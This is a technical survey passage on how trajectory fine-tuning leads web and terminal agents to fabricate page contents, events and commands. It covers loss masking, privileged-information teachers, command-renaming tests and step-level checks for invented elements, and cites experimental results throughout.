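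Training data for web agents can depend on information the agent never sees. Jin and colleagues point out that the reference actions in datasets for graphical interfaces may rest on the page's underlying code or on a replay of later steps, neither of which the agent gets. They use the term "perceptual aliasing" for situations that look the same to the agent but call for different actions. In these situations, even the best possible agent does worse than the reference. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives a formal criterion for when an imitator can match an expert from what it observes. The paper shows that the criterion is necessary by constructing a case that violates it, where the expert scores 1 and the imitator averages 0.5.

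A hidden fact also does no lasting harm if it is the same every time. The student can learn it, as the padlock model learned the ten fixed digits. Much knowledge about software is like this. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Screenshot Knows*, give the example of a phone agent that has to switch on "Soft Wrap" in a text editor. The setting is inside a menu, and the screen doesn't show which one until the agent opens it. But the setting stays in the same menu, so an agent that has learned its location can state it without seeing it.

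One training method used the next screenshot to teach this kind of knowledge. The student attempted a step, and a copy of the same model, given the next screenshot as well, rescored the attempt word by word. Training used these scores only when the student's action was wrong and the better-informed copy produced the recorded one. On AndroidWorld, success rose to 52.7%, from 47.1% with reinforcement learning alone. The same procedure without the next screenshot reached 49.6%, so the screenshot accounts for about three points of the gain.

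This is good evidence that information from the future can help an agent act, though it is less reassuring about the agent's reasoning. Training covered the reasoning too, but the filter checked only the action, so reasoning that mentions the next screen could pass.

Unlike a player with a single guess, a web agent can often look for information before it writes. The student in the shop might be able to open the item's page, where the stock level appears as text. But to learn this from a teacher, the student needs examples of looking, and a teacher that already has the answer doesn't provide them.

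Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better than Your Teacher*, ran an experiment that bears on this. Their student, Llama3-8B, played ALFWorld, a text game about household chores in which the player has to search for objects. The teacher, GPT-4o, knew where everything was and corrected the student's reasons and actions. Choudhury and Sodhi wrote five versions of the teacher's instructions, which allowed it to use its hidden information more and more freely. Before the corrections the student completed 65.7% of tasks. After one round of training, the results were:

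| How the teacher used its hidden information | Student's success |
|---|---|
| Barely | 73.1% |
| To choose the action, while giving a reason the student could have found | 91.0% |
| Openly, naming the hidden facts in its reasons | 5.2% |

The student could have worked out for itself, for example, that kettles are usually on stove burners. That reason is generally true and helps the student decide where to look. Training on a reason that names the exact location teaches the student to state a location it can't know. The teacher's actions changed along with its reasons, so the collapse to 5.2% may be due as much to the actions as to the reasons. Choudhury and Sodhi did not count false statements, only completed tasks.

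A student was also trained on WebShop, the simulated store, with a teacher that was given a suitable product for each request and told not to reveal it. The student's score rose from 29.4 to 61.8, above GPT-4o's own 58.4. So a teacher with hidden information can help train a web agent if it keeps that information out of the reasons it writes. The WebShop experiment did not test a teacher that reveals the information.

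### Training on the student's own attempts

The argument also changes if the student trains on its own interactions with the environment. In the teacher's records, an order goes through every time after the words "in stock". In the student's own records it goes through 70% of the time, because the student's words have no connection to the label. Douglas and colleagues prove the general version of this. With o for the hidden observation, π for the expert's policy and τ for the probability that action a leads to outcome s, a model trained on the expert's records learns

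Q(s | a) = Σₒ τ(s | a, o) P(o) π(a | o) / P(a).

The factor π(a | o) / P(a) is there because the expert's action carries information about o. Data from the student's own attempts gives

Q(s | a) = Σₒ τ(s | a, o) P(o),

which is the correct probability for an agent that acts without seeing o. Nobody has to reveal the hidden observation for this to work, but the outcomes have to be real ones.

This removes the false certainty, but the student may still guess. It could learn that its stock statements are unreliable and still write them if nothing in training favours leaving them out. The student may also keep guessing when a better-informed teacher marks its attempts. Ortega and colleagues propose this kind of training, in which an expert gives the right action at each point the student reaches. In the stock example, the expert would still answer "in stock" for 70% of pages that look the same,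 and the student would learn to guess in that proportion.

There is some evidence for this in mathematics. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews on-policy self-distillation, in which a student model writes a solution without help. The teacher, an equally capable copy of the model that also has the reference solution, then scores each word, and training moves the student towards those scores.

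Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DAPD*, counted how often models trained this way presented an unsupported answer as known and built a derivation around it. Across five sizes of the Qwen3 model, such claims rose during training from 13 to 37 per 10,000 solutions. Average accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell from 59.6% to 53.2%.

To test whether the unequal information caused the unsupported claims, Wu and colleagues left the teacher unchanged and showed the student its own finished solution during training, so that both had a complete solution to look at. Late in training, the student made 45% fewer unsupported claims than with the ordinary method, and its accuracy was 6.2 points higher.

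That supports the argument, though not conclusively. With this change, training no longer acts directly on the student as people will use it, when it can't see a solution. A gain of 6.2 points would return accuracy to roughly where it started, and training that simply changed the student less might do the same. The claims were also rare throughout, appearing in under 0.4% of solutions, and all five models belong to one family.

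### The closest experiments on imitation

Trajectory fine-tuning trains a model to imitate finished text, and the best-controlled test of this kind of imitation comes from medicine. Radiologists often have a patient's earlier scans when they describe a chest X-ray, and they write phrases like "new from prior exam". A model trained on such reports but given only the current image also starts to mention earlier exams. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) described this as a general fault of such systems in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*.

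Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, trained MedGemma-4B in two ways. One version learned to write reports from a single image. The other also received what the radiologist would have had, including any earlier scans. The researchers then tested both versions without this extra material and counted reports that contained words such as "previous", "unchanged" or "worsened". In the findings section, such words appeared in 22.9% of the first version's reports and 10.7% of the second's. In the overall impression section, the shares were 43.8% and 25.8%.

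Both versions learned from human reports that mention earlier scans, and both took the same test, so the difference comes from the inputs they received in training, as the argument predicts. A word count is a rough measure, since "increased" can describe a single image. The second version still produced many such phrases, and it received other material besides the earlier scans.

The alternative is to leave the student's input unchanged and delete from its training text whatever that input cannot support. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) found that 43.0% of one model's reports referred to earlier exams. After the researchers removed such sentences from the training reports and retrained the model, these references fell by 99.8%, while a score for clinical accuracy fell by 4.0%. The same program selected the sentences to delete and counted the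 references, so both counts would omit any references it failed to recognise.

In a related effect, language models express less doubt when they are shown a solution. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, had a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model solve mathematics problems with and without being shown a full solution. The model used words like "wait", "maybe" and "check" about 183 times per answer without the solution and about nine times with it.

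They then trained two copies of the model on 800 correct answers each. The copy trained on unaided answers scored 51.0% on AIME24, a mathematics competition, close to the original model's 54.8%. The copy trained on answers written with the solution in view scored 20.2%. AIME has only thirty questions, and Robert and Qader warn that scores on it can differ by fifteen points between random seeds. The second copy's drop was larger than that, and its score on a test of 500 problems also fell, from 92.2% to 65.5%.

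This matches the stock example, where the teacher never writes that it can't tell. But the aided answers were also about a sixth as long as the unaided ones, and training on short answers might itself lower accuracy. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy and expressions of doubt but did not count invented facts.

None of these experiments counted fabricated observations in a web agent, so applying the argument to a web agent's written thoughts is still an inference. In one known case that fits the argument well, Hu and colleagues' student reported a price of $799 on a page without prices after learning from thoughts written by a model that could see later pages. How often this happens is harder to predict than the 42% in the stock example suggests. Real pages usually contain some hints, and a student that started as a general language model was trained on plenty of text in which people admit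 they don't know something.

Researchers could repeat the radiology experiment on web agents with few changes. They would train two students on the same teacher thoughts, one with the teacher's full view of each page and the other with the reduced view. They would then test both students on the reduced view and count the unsupported statements each one makes.

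## Two further routes: learning to write page text, and memorising commands

Trajectories also contain page text, which the teacher didn't write, and command names that recur across many examples. Both can lead a student to fabricate, even if every thought in the data is true and the student sees everything the teacher saw. A student trained to produce page text may write a page itself instead of waiting for the browser. It may also keep issuing a command that it produced thousands of times in training, even in an environment that doesn't have that command.

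### What the loss mask leaves out

The loss mask decides whether a student trains on page text. Suppose the student reads accessibility trees, and a teacher has recorded this short trajectory on the payment form:

| Part | Text | Written by | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | "Pay the invoice and give me the receipt number." | User | 0 |
| Observation | Two filled card fields; buttons "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" | Browser | 0 |
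| Thought | "Both card fields are filled in, so I will press 'Confirm Payment'." | Teacher | 1 |
| Action | click "Confirm Payment" | Teacher | 1 |
| Observation | "Payment received. Receipt 4471." | Browser | 0 |
| Answer | "The payment went through. Your receipt number is 4471." | Teacher | 1 |

The number 4471, treated here as a single token for simplicity, occurs twice. In the browser's text its mask is 0, so it adds nothing to the loss. In the answer its mask is 1, so the student has to predict it. By then the second observation is part of the input, and the student can get the number right by copying it. Training on the answer therefore teaches the student to read the number from the browser's text.

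If the developer set the mask to 1 for the browser's text too, the loss would gain the term

−log p("4471" | everything up to "Receipt").

Nothing earlier in the trajectory contains the receipt number. If all 10,000 four-digit numbers are equally likely, the average loss on new receipts can't fall below ln 10,000, or about 9.2, while the loss on the copied number can fall almost to zero. Training on the extra term can therefore only teach the student to produce a number that looks like a receipt number.

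Masking the browser's text is the usual practice. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), on models that write code to examine images, uses the same mask of ones and zeros as the formula in the first section. *AgentMath* (2025) masks the output of a code interpreter so that the model doesn't memorise results. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on agents that query databases, gives a further reason for masking in reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of text that led to a reward. Without the mask, training would reward or penalise the model for database rows it didn't generate.

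Developers can also mask some of the teacher's text. *FaithEyes* (2026) trains on trajectories in which a deliberately wrong attempt comes before a correct one. The wrong attempt stays in the input with a mask of 0, so the student can learn to recover from the mistake without learning to make it. The same masking would suit Hu and colleagues' recovery trajectories, where the student may otherwise train on the wrong action.

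A student can still learn to write page content when observations are masked, because it is trained on the thoughts (which have a mask of 1), and these often describe the page. Masking observations therefore does not protect against the faulty thoughts described in the previous two sections.

Direct training on page text mainly affects agents that read pages as text. Language models usually take in a screenshot as numerical features and can't produce one as output, so an agent like Fara-1.5 has no screenshot tokens to predict. It can still make up what a screenshot shows, but it would have to learn this from the thoughts in its training data.

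### A warning about unmasked pages

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook organised around failed training runs, explains how to train a web agent on trajectories recorded from Anthropic's Claude. Verma warns that a student trained to predict search results, page code and tool responses learns to "hallucinate the environment". The student writes what a tool would probably have returned instead of calling it. A web agent would therefore invent page contents, field values and confirmation screens. Verma adds that the loss still falls smoothly, so a developer who watches only the loss won't notice.

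Verma presents this as a rule of practice, without measurements. The mechanism is plausible, but the chapter does not compare a student trained with masking to one trained without it.

A developer can train on the wrong tokens by accident. TRL, a training library from Hugging Face, finds the agent's own text by looking for markers in the model's chat template, the pattern that joins the parts of a conversation into one text. According to Verma, the template of Qwen3.5 lacks these markers. The library then either stops with an error or returns an all-zero mask, so the student trains on nothing. If the developer leaves the mask off, the student trains on all the text, including instructions and pages.

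Verma's remedy is to label each piece of text by its source while building the trajectory, and to run a few checks before training. The mask must be as long as the text, contain some ones, and be 0 on all tool results and 1 on all tool calls. Verma also recommends decoding one example to see which words the mask selects, and having the model write freely after training, since its output can be broken even when the loss is falling.

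### Training on terminal output

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tested the opposite advice. Their agents worked in a terminal, where an agent types commands and the computer prints text in reply. The researchers trained some students to predict this text as well as the teacher's thoughts and commands. With A for the tokens written by the teacher and O for the tokens printed by the terminal, the loss is

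L(λ) = −[ Σ_A log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) + λ Σ_O log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) ] / ( |A| + λ|O| ).

The first sum runs over the teacher's |A| tokens and the second over the terminal's |O| tokens. The weight λ sets how much the terminal's text counts. At λ = 0 the formula gives the ordinary masked loss. At λ = 1, which Zhang and colleagues call ActObs, the teacher's and terminal's tokens count equally. The task instructions stay masked in both cases.

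Terminal output made up about 45% of their training text. In a 100-token trajectory with that share, terminal output carries 45% of the total weight at λ = 1 and 0.25 × 45 / (55 + 0.25 × 45), or about 17%, at λ = 0.25.

The students were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and the teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2. Each student trained on the same 50,000 trajectories, once with λ = 0 and once with λ = 1. All four resulting models then went through the same reinforcement learning on 2,392 other terminal tasks, with no loss on terminal output. The table shows the percentage of the 89 terminal tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 that each model solved in a single attempt, and the percentage it solved at least once in sixteen attempts.

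| Training | 4B, one attempt | 4B, sixteen attempts | 8B, one attempt | 8B, sixteen attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.2 | 5.6 | 2.7 | 11.2 |
| Teacher's text only | 4.5 | 16.9 | 9.2 | 24.7 |
| Teacher's text and terminal output | 4.4 | 18.0 | 7.9 | 22.5 |
| Teacher's text only, then reinforcement learning | 5.6 | 18.0 | 12.3 | 23.6 |
| Both, then reinforcement learning | 7.2 | 19.1 | 11.0 | 27.0 |

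Directly after fine-tuning, training on terminal output made little difference to the smaller model and slightly hurt the larger one. After reinforcement learning, it helped the smaller model with both one and sixteen attempts, while the larger model solved more tasks in sixteen attempts but fewer in one. The 3.4-point gain in the last column is about two standard errors, and the standard errors cover only variation between attempts, not between training runs.

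The more interesting result for hallucination comes from a separate test, in which Zhang and colleagues measured how much probability each model gave to the terminal's actual output in 300 trajectories that the models had not trained on. The student trained only on the teacher's text predicted most of this output worse than the original Qwen3 model did, so ordinary masked training had made it worse at anticipating what its commands would do. The student that also trained on terminal output predicted that output, including error messages, better than the original model did.

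The researchers traced this to the direction of the training updates. At first, updates that improved the student's commands also tended to improve its predictions of the output. The cosine similarity between the two kinds of update was 0.83, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. After 10 to 20 steps it had fallen to about zero, so learning to imitate commands no longer helped the student predict their output.

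The study doesn't test Verma's warning directly. Zhang and colleagues measured task success, the variety of the agents' commands and how often agents repeated themselves, but not how often they wrote terminal output they had never received. They also name web agents as an open question. Terminal output is probably easier to predict than a web page, since a terminal repeats the typed command, while a page may contain prices and receipt numbers that no one could guess.

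Two of their control runs may show the danger. A student trained only on terminal output solved no tasks, although the original model solved 2.7%. A student that learned from the teacher's text and then trained only on terminal output also solved none. Such a student might write terminal output where a command should go, an extreme form of what Verma describes. But the published results include only the zero scores, not what these students wrote.

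### Predicting a page and writing one

Verma's warning and the benefits of ActObs can both be real, because predicting an observation during training is different from writing one at run time. At run time, the student writes a thought, an action and a token that ends its turn. The surrounding program then stops the student, carries out the action and inserts the real page, so the student doesn't write page text at that point, even if it has learned to predict it.

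This depends on the agent stopping. If it doesn't produce the end token and the program doesn't cut it off, it continues with what usually follows an action in its training data, which is a page. The end token therefore needs a mask of 1, so that the student learns to produce it. A student trained on observations may be more likely to write a convincing page when it doesn't stop.

A masked student can fail in this way too. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuned agent that had to query a database for the number of medals won by the United States. It gave the column heading "Total" as its answer without running a query, then wrote two further questions from the user, about gold and bronze medals, and answered both. The fine-tuned agents in this part of the study were AgentLM and Agent-FLAN, both based on Meta's Llama 2 and trained with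 a loss on their own text only. Llama 2's original training included a great deal of dialogue, and masking the user's words during fine-tuning doesn't remove the ability to write them. This is a single case, and the researchers had also changed the names of the agent's commands, so it can't show how common the problem is.

Learning which pages are likely could also affect what the student writes in its thoughts. A student that has learned that "Payment received" usually follows a click on "Confirm Payment" could write in its next thought that the payment was received, even when it failed. But a student with a good idea of what should follow might notice sooner that something went wrong. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to train web agents with λ = 0 and λ = 1 on the same trajectories and count unsupported statements.

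### Learning a format too well

Commands have a mask of 1 under every scheme described so far, so the student always trains on their names. The instructions at the start of each training example usually include the same list of valid commands. The student can predict the token "click" by reading the list or by remembering that "click" nearly always comes at this point. Both methods give the same low loss, so training doesn't favour reading the list.

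*Agent-FLAN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) described an early version of this problem. When Llama 2 was trained on trajectories, its loss on the fixed format quickly fell to 0.04 while its loss on the content stayed at 0.54, so it had learned the layout of a tool call long before it learned when to make one. The paper distinguished "format hallucination", in which the model answers an ordinary question in the layout of its training data, with labels such as "Thought:" and "Action:", from "action hallucination", in which it calls a function that doesn't exist when a question suggests one.

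To measure these faults, they built a test called Agent-H from 1,845 examples. It checks replies that should have been plain text for the labels above and for phrases like "I need to call". The score is 100 minus the average of the two error rates, so higher is better.

| Model, all with 7 billion parameters | Agent-H score |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, without trajectory training | 78.7 |
| FireAct | 40.4 |
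| AgentTuning, as retrained by Chen and colleagues | 83.9 to 84.5 |
| Agent-FLAN without negative examples | 84.5 |
| Agent-FLAN | 89.1 |

FireAct, an earlier fine-tuned agent, did far worse than the original model. But AgentTuning, the method behind AgentLM, did better than the original, even though Chen and colleagues describe its hallucination as severe. Whether trajectory fine-tuning made this fault more common therefore depended on the method and the data.

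Chen and colleagues blamed gaps in the data, which included tasks that came with tools and ordinary conversations without any, but no requests for a missing tool and no ordinary questions asked while tools were available. Adding both kinds as negative examples, with plain replies, raised the score from 84.5 to 89.1. The stock example in the previous section has the same kind of gap, since the student never saw a teacher write that the page didn't give the answer.

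Agent-H checks for keywords in short exchanges. It tests whether a model calls a tool at the wrong time, but not whether a web agent invents a button or command while working on a page.

### Renaming the commands

Gu and colleagues devised a more direct test of memorised commands, called PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation). They renamed the commands in an agent's instructions and left the tasks unchanged. One version used synonyms, such as "select" for "click", and the other used meaningless symbols, such as "z2". The instructions still described what each command did, and a small program translated the new names back before they reached the environment. If the agent used an old name, it got an error message. An agent that reads its instructions should do about as well as before.

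WebShop is a simulated store where agents are scored on how well the product they choose fits the request. Scores collapsed for most agents trained on trajectories from the same benchmark.

| Agent | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 |
| AgentLM-7B | 55.2 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14B | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
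| AgentLM-70B | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Agent-FLAN | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0 |

With the original names, AgentLM-14B had the highest score in the table, well above the commercial models. A developer who tested only with those names would have concluded that it was the best model for the shopping task.

The comparison doesn't include Llama 2 before trajectory training, and the commercial models differ from AgentLM in many ways besides that training. A second set of tests, on the AgentGym benchmark, is better controlled because Gu and colleagues fine-tuned newer models themselves and tested each one before and after.

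| Model and task | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B on WebShop, before | 28.3 | 11.6 | 16.1 |
| Gemma3-4B on WebShop, after | 85.8 | 50.6 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-8B on WebShop, before | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-8B on WebShop, after | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, before | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, after | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |

On WebShop, renaming the commands lowered the newer models' scores much less than AgentLM's. With unfamiliar command names, Qwen3-8B still scored more than five times as high as before fine-tuning, so most of what it had learned did not depend on the old names. On ALFWorld, the game of household chores, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's score by five points with the original names but lowered it by more than ten with the new ones.

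In the records, agents repeated commands that no longer existed. One agent had to find a men's dress shirt in a shop where "press" had replaced "click". It wrote that it should select the right filters, which was correct, and then tried to click on a filter. It received an error message explaining that "click" was invalid and that it should use "press", but its next action was another click, on a size. In the household game, another agent used "go to" for a desk, read that it should use "navigate to", and then used "go to" for a drawer. These are fabricated actions, although the agents' thoughts were sound.

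Gu and colleagues counted such calls in the AgentGym tasks. In SciWorld, a text game about science experiments with 26 commands, Gemma3-4B used an old name 0.15 times per task before fine-tuning and 13.2 times afterwards when the new names were synonyms. For Qwen3-8B the count rose from 0.01 to 3.7. The comparison uses the same models on the same tasks, so it is good evidence that trajectory fine-tuning makes models more likely to issue commands from memory.

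*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that call travel and map tools. The researchers replaced a tool's name with a meaningless one and measured calls to the old name. This measure was between 1.6 and 7.9 for the original model, depending on the tool, and between 7.3 and 37.9 for versions fine-tuned on demonstrations. It didn't rise steadily with more fine-tuning. For one tool, it peaked at 37.9 early in training and then settled at around 24.

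### Measuring the preference for old names

An agent may prefer an old name without failing when it disappears. To measure this, Gu and colleagues made both names valid at the same time and counted which one the agent used. For task k, let nₖ be the number of calls with the original name and mₖ the number with the synonym. With K tasks in total, they define Interface Reliance as

IR = exp( (1/K) Σₖ log[ (nₖ + α) / (mₖ + α) ] ).

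The constant α, normally 1, prevents division by zero. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and higher ratios mean that the agent favours the original name. Each agent took the test twice, with the two names listed in opposite orders, because models may favour whichever comes first.

In the paper's example, an agent uses only the synonym, once, in one task and only the original name, twenty times, in another. The ratios are (0 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and (20 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 21. Their ordinary average is 10.75, which comes almost entirely from the second task. Interface Reliance uses the geometric mean instead, which is √(0.5 × 21), or about 3.2.

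Fine-tuning raised the value in some environments. In SciWorld, the value rose from 0.88 to 7.69 for Gemma3-4B and from 0.53 to 2.65 for Qwen3-8B. In Wordle, a word-guessing game with a single command, it stayed close to 1.

The score depends on the length of the task as well as the strength of the preference. On the version of ALFWorld in the older AgentBench benchmark, AgentLM-14B, which the paper also labels 13B, scored 15.5 with α at 1, 29.8 with α at 0.5 and 8.3 with α at 2. An agent that used the original name about fourteen and a half times per task and never used the synonym would get almost exactly these scores (15.5/1 = 15.5, 15/0.5 = 30 and 16.5/2 = 8.25). An agent that made one call per task couldn't score above 2 with α at 1, even if it always chose the original name.

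The names being compared also differ between environments. In the AgentBench version of ALFWorld, Gu and colleagues changed the labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION" but not the commands for moving around the house. The score of 15.5 is therefore evidence that the agent had memorised a format rather than a command, much like the models Chen and colleagues described.

### When a drop in score has another cause

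Memorised commands explain the largest collapse in the study less well than they seem to. On WebShop, where AgentLM's scores fell to almost nothing, its Interface Reliance was 1.00 for the 13B model and 0.93 for the 70B model. These values mean that the agents showed no overall preference for the original name when both were available, whereas a strong preference for "click" should have produced a higher value. The agents may have used whichever name came first in the list, in which case the effects of the two orders would cancel out. Gu and colleagues counted old commands only in the AgentGym tasks, so it is unclear how often AgentLM called "click" when it failed on this version of WebShop. Other changes in the rewritten instructions may have caused the failures.

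GPT-5-mini shows more clearly that a score can fall for reasons other than memorised commands. The researchers had not fine-tuned it on these trajectories. It handled the synonyms well, but its score fell from 36.2 to 1.25 with the symbols. On the AgentGym version of WebShop, its score fell from 21.9 to about 7 under both kinds of renaming, even though it used the old commands 0.00 times per task.

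Models can also bring habits from their original training. In a database task, the researchers replaced the tag that marks a block of code as SQL, a standard language for database queries. Gemma3-4B used the old tag 6.9 times per task before fine-tuning and 0.4 times afterwards. The tag is common in programming text, so the model probably learned it long before it was trained on any agent's trajectory. Aghzal and colleagues' experiment showed that untuned models also invent page elements.

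Gu and colleagues suggest that students memorise names when they have to learn many commands from few examples. This fits SciWorld, which has 26 commands, and may help explain the difference between the two versions of WebShop. AgentLM learned from 351 shopping trajectories and the newer models from 3,930. But the newer models were also better to begin with, so the amount of data may not be the reason. The database task in AgentBench fits only partly. It has two commands and 538 trajectories, and under the synonyms AgentLM-7B improved from 24 to 31.7 while AgentLM-70B fell from 42 to 2.

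More training sometimes reduces the problem. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on AgentBench trajectories for eight passes through the data. On the database task, the score with the original names rose at first while the score with new names fell, but the score with new names later recovered. In SciWorld, the gap between the two scores remained throughout. A developer who stops training when the score with the original names looks best may therefore pick a version that depends more heavily on those names.

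Zhang and colleagues' terminal experiments suggest why error messages did so little to correct the agents. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B responded to 40.5% of errors by repeating exactly the same command. This rose to 55.5% after training on the teacher's text, and to 51.9% when the training also included terminal output. Reinforcement learning brought both below 1%. An agent with this habit will have trouble abandoning a command that doesn't exist, although repeating a real command is not itself a fabrication.

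Developers can usually keep command names the same in training and use, but Verma points out two places where they may fail to. Claude's trajectories use Claude's format for tool calls, so a developer has to translate them into the student's format before training. The program that runs the finished agent must then recognise that same format, or it can't read the agent's commands.

Developers have no such control over the buttons on other people's websites. A student trained on a few self-hosted sites might see the same "Add to Cart" button hundreds of times and later try to press it in a shop whose button reads "Add to Basket". As with commands, the student can predict a familiar label from the page or from memory. But Gu and colleagues renamed only commands and format labels, so their results don't show whether web agents memorise buttons this way.

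## Detecting an invented element or event at a single step

An agent that reads an accessibility tree has to name the element it wants to act on, so a program can check whether that element exists. The program takes the target from the action and looks for it among the page's elements. With E(oₜ) for the elements in the current observation and e(aₜ) for the action's target, the action fails the check if

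e(aₜ) ∉ E(oₜ).

On the payment form, E contains the two card fields, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", so a click on submit-btn fails the check. The check takes almost no compute and needs no second model. But it misses inventions that end in a click on a real element, and it can't detect invented events.

### What matching catches and misses

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, applied this check to GPT-5-nano, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, on live websites. The share of invalid actions was 34.0% when the model wrote out each action in full, including the target, and 2.0% when it picked a number from a list of valid actions. It was 3.0% in a third version with a larger set of commands, including a Google search and a jump to any web address.

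The lower rates don't mean that the model understood the pages better. Aghzal and colleagues found that, when uncertain, the model invented actions if it had to write them in full and chose arbitrarily if it had to give the number of a listed action. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that a payment form has a "Submit" button but must answer with a number. Any action it picks from the list, such as clicking "Cancel", will exist, so it will pass the check, and the false belief will appear only in the agent's thought, if at all.

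With the larger set of commands, the agent can type a web address itself. The address doesn't have to appear on the page, so a program can only test it by opening it. Of GPT-5-nano's jumps to an address, 32.0% led to pages that don't exist, compared with 31.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 25.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A language model judged this by whether the page showed any information, so the count might include pages that failed to load for another reason. It would also miss invented addresses that happen to lead to real pages.

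A failed match can also be a false alarm. MIRAGE-Bench (Zhang et al.) describes an agent that called click('339') when the button's identifier was a339. The button was real and the agent had dropped a letter, possibly because most identifiers on the page were plain numbers. A simple matching program would classify this slip with submit-btn. Checking for near matches and reading the agent's thought to see which button it meant would distinguish the two.

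Checking that the identifier and label are correct does not catch every error. In one MIRAGE-Bench task, a user asks for a list of incidents sorted by "Company eye", a column that does not exist. An agent based on GPT-4o wrote that it could see "Company", gave the correct identifier and clicked it. The error is detectable only by comparing the agent's choice with the user's request. Zhang and colleagues count this as hallucination because the agent acted as though the requested column existed. Under Liu and colleagues' narrower definition, it is arguably a failure to follow instructions, since the agent described the page's options accurately.

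In a similar task, an agent had to sort by a non-existent column called "Heavy shoulder". It clicked an element with the identifier a265 and commented that it was "assuming" this was the right column. If a265 belongs to some other element, a check of the click finds no error, and the comment is the only evidence of the invention.

### Clicks at screen coordinates

For an agent that works from screenshots, matching by target can never fail, because every position on the page belongs to some element, even if only the background. A useful check has to compare the element at the click point with the intended element named in the thought. It should also look for that name elsewhere on the page, to tell an invented button from a badly aimed click. On the payment form, the comparison could give the following results.

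| What the thought names | What lies at the click point | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| "Submit" | "Confirm Payment" | Invented button, useful click |
| "Submit" | Blank background | Invented button, wasted click |
| "Confirm Payment" | "Cancel" | Real button, badly aimed click |
| The words "Card number", to open a list of saved cards | The words "Card number", which are plain text | Real text, invented function |

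This comparison needs more judgement than matching identifiers does. An agent may write "the magnifying glass" for a button that the page's code labels "Search", and on a poorly maintained site the button may have no label at all. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that checks based on running the code can greatly reduce programming agents' errors, but that these checks depend on a formal structure that other settings lack. For screenshots, a language model would probably have to make the comparison, and it can also misread the page.

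Two examples from a large benchmark of web tasks show how hard it can be to judge whether a step is a hallucination. In *WebRetriever*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 800 websites and described two steps by Gemini 2.5 Pro as hallucinations. The model worked from the visible part of each page.

In the first, the task was to view a chart comparing the share prices of NVIDIA and Microsoft since the start of the year. The agent reasoned that clicking "NVIDIA Corp" would open a page with more detail, but the place it clicked was not interactive. The company's name was on the page, so a program that compared only names would pass this click. It would also need to check whether the text was a link. The error is fairly mild, since a screenshot often doesn't show which text is clickable, but the agent acted on a function that the page did not have.

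The second task was to view Stephen Curry's scoring in his most recent basketball game. In its thought, the agent correctly noted that the page showed his season statistics and game log. It then decided to click the score of the latest game for details, although the score was already visible. Dong and colleagues call this a hallucination because the click was unnecessary.

That label is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues count a wrong action as a hallucination only if it relies on something the agent made up or misperceived. This click would qualify if the agent believed that the page did not show the score. Its thought doesn't settle this, because it may have wanted a fuller breakdown than the page gave, which the wording of the task allows. Without a false statement about the page, the click is better described as inefficient.

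An automatic check can't distinguish fabrications from ordinary mistakes just by flagging actions that leave the page unchanged. In the study by Aghzal, Stein and Yao, about 34% of GPT-5-nano's actions had no effect on the page. Some of these may have been based on invented functions, but others would be ordinary mistakes, such as selecting an option that was already selected. An unchanged page is still a reason to read the thought more closely.

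### Testing models at frozen moments

None of these checks can catch a false statement about an event, such as "Payment received" after a click that did nothing. To catch one, someone has to compare the agent's thought with what it was shown. Comparing several models this way is difficult on live sites, because pages change and two attempts at the same task soon lead to different pages.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem with what they call contextual snapshots. They ran agents on tasks in six simulated or self-hosted environments, including shops, office software and a chat system for a fictional company. They looked for steps at which agents are prone to invent things and saved the complete input at each one, including the instructions, the history and the current page. They kept a step only if its input contained enough evidence for a correct decision. Any model can then receive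 the same input and write the next thought and action, but the action is not executed.

To test for invented events, they took steps where an agent had tried to switch from one colleague's chat to another's. They replaced the next page with a copy of the previous one, so the switch had visibly failed. One model wrote that "we should now be in a chat window with Huang Jie" and typed its message for Huang Jie into the wrong conversation.

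Other snapshots contain a question that the agent can't answer. In one, the agent has asked a colleague for a list of people at a meeting, and the colleague asks which department organised the meeting. The input doesn't include the department. DeepSeek-chat answered that it was Engineering, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped and asked the user.

To enlarge this group, Zhang et al. had OpenAI's o4-mini write alternative questions from the colleague and insert them into the saved page. The changes affected less than 1% of the page's structure on average, so the new snapshots closely resemble the originals and are less informative than the same number of independent cases.

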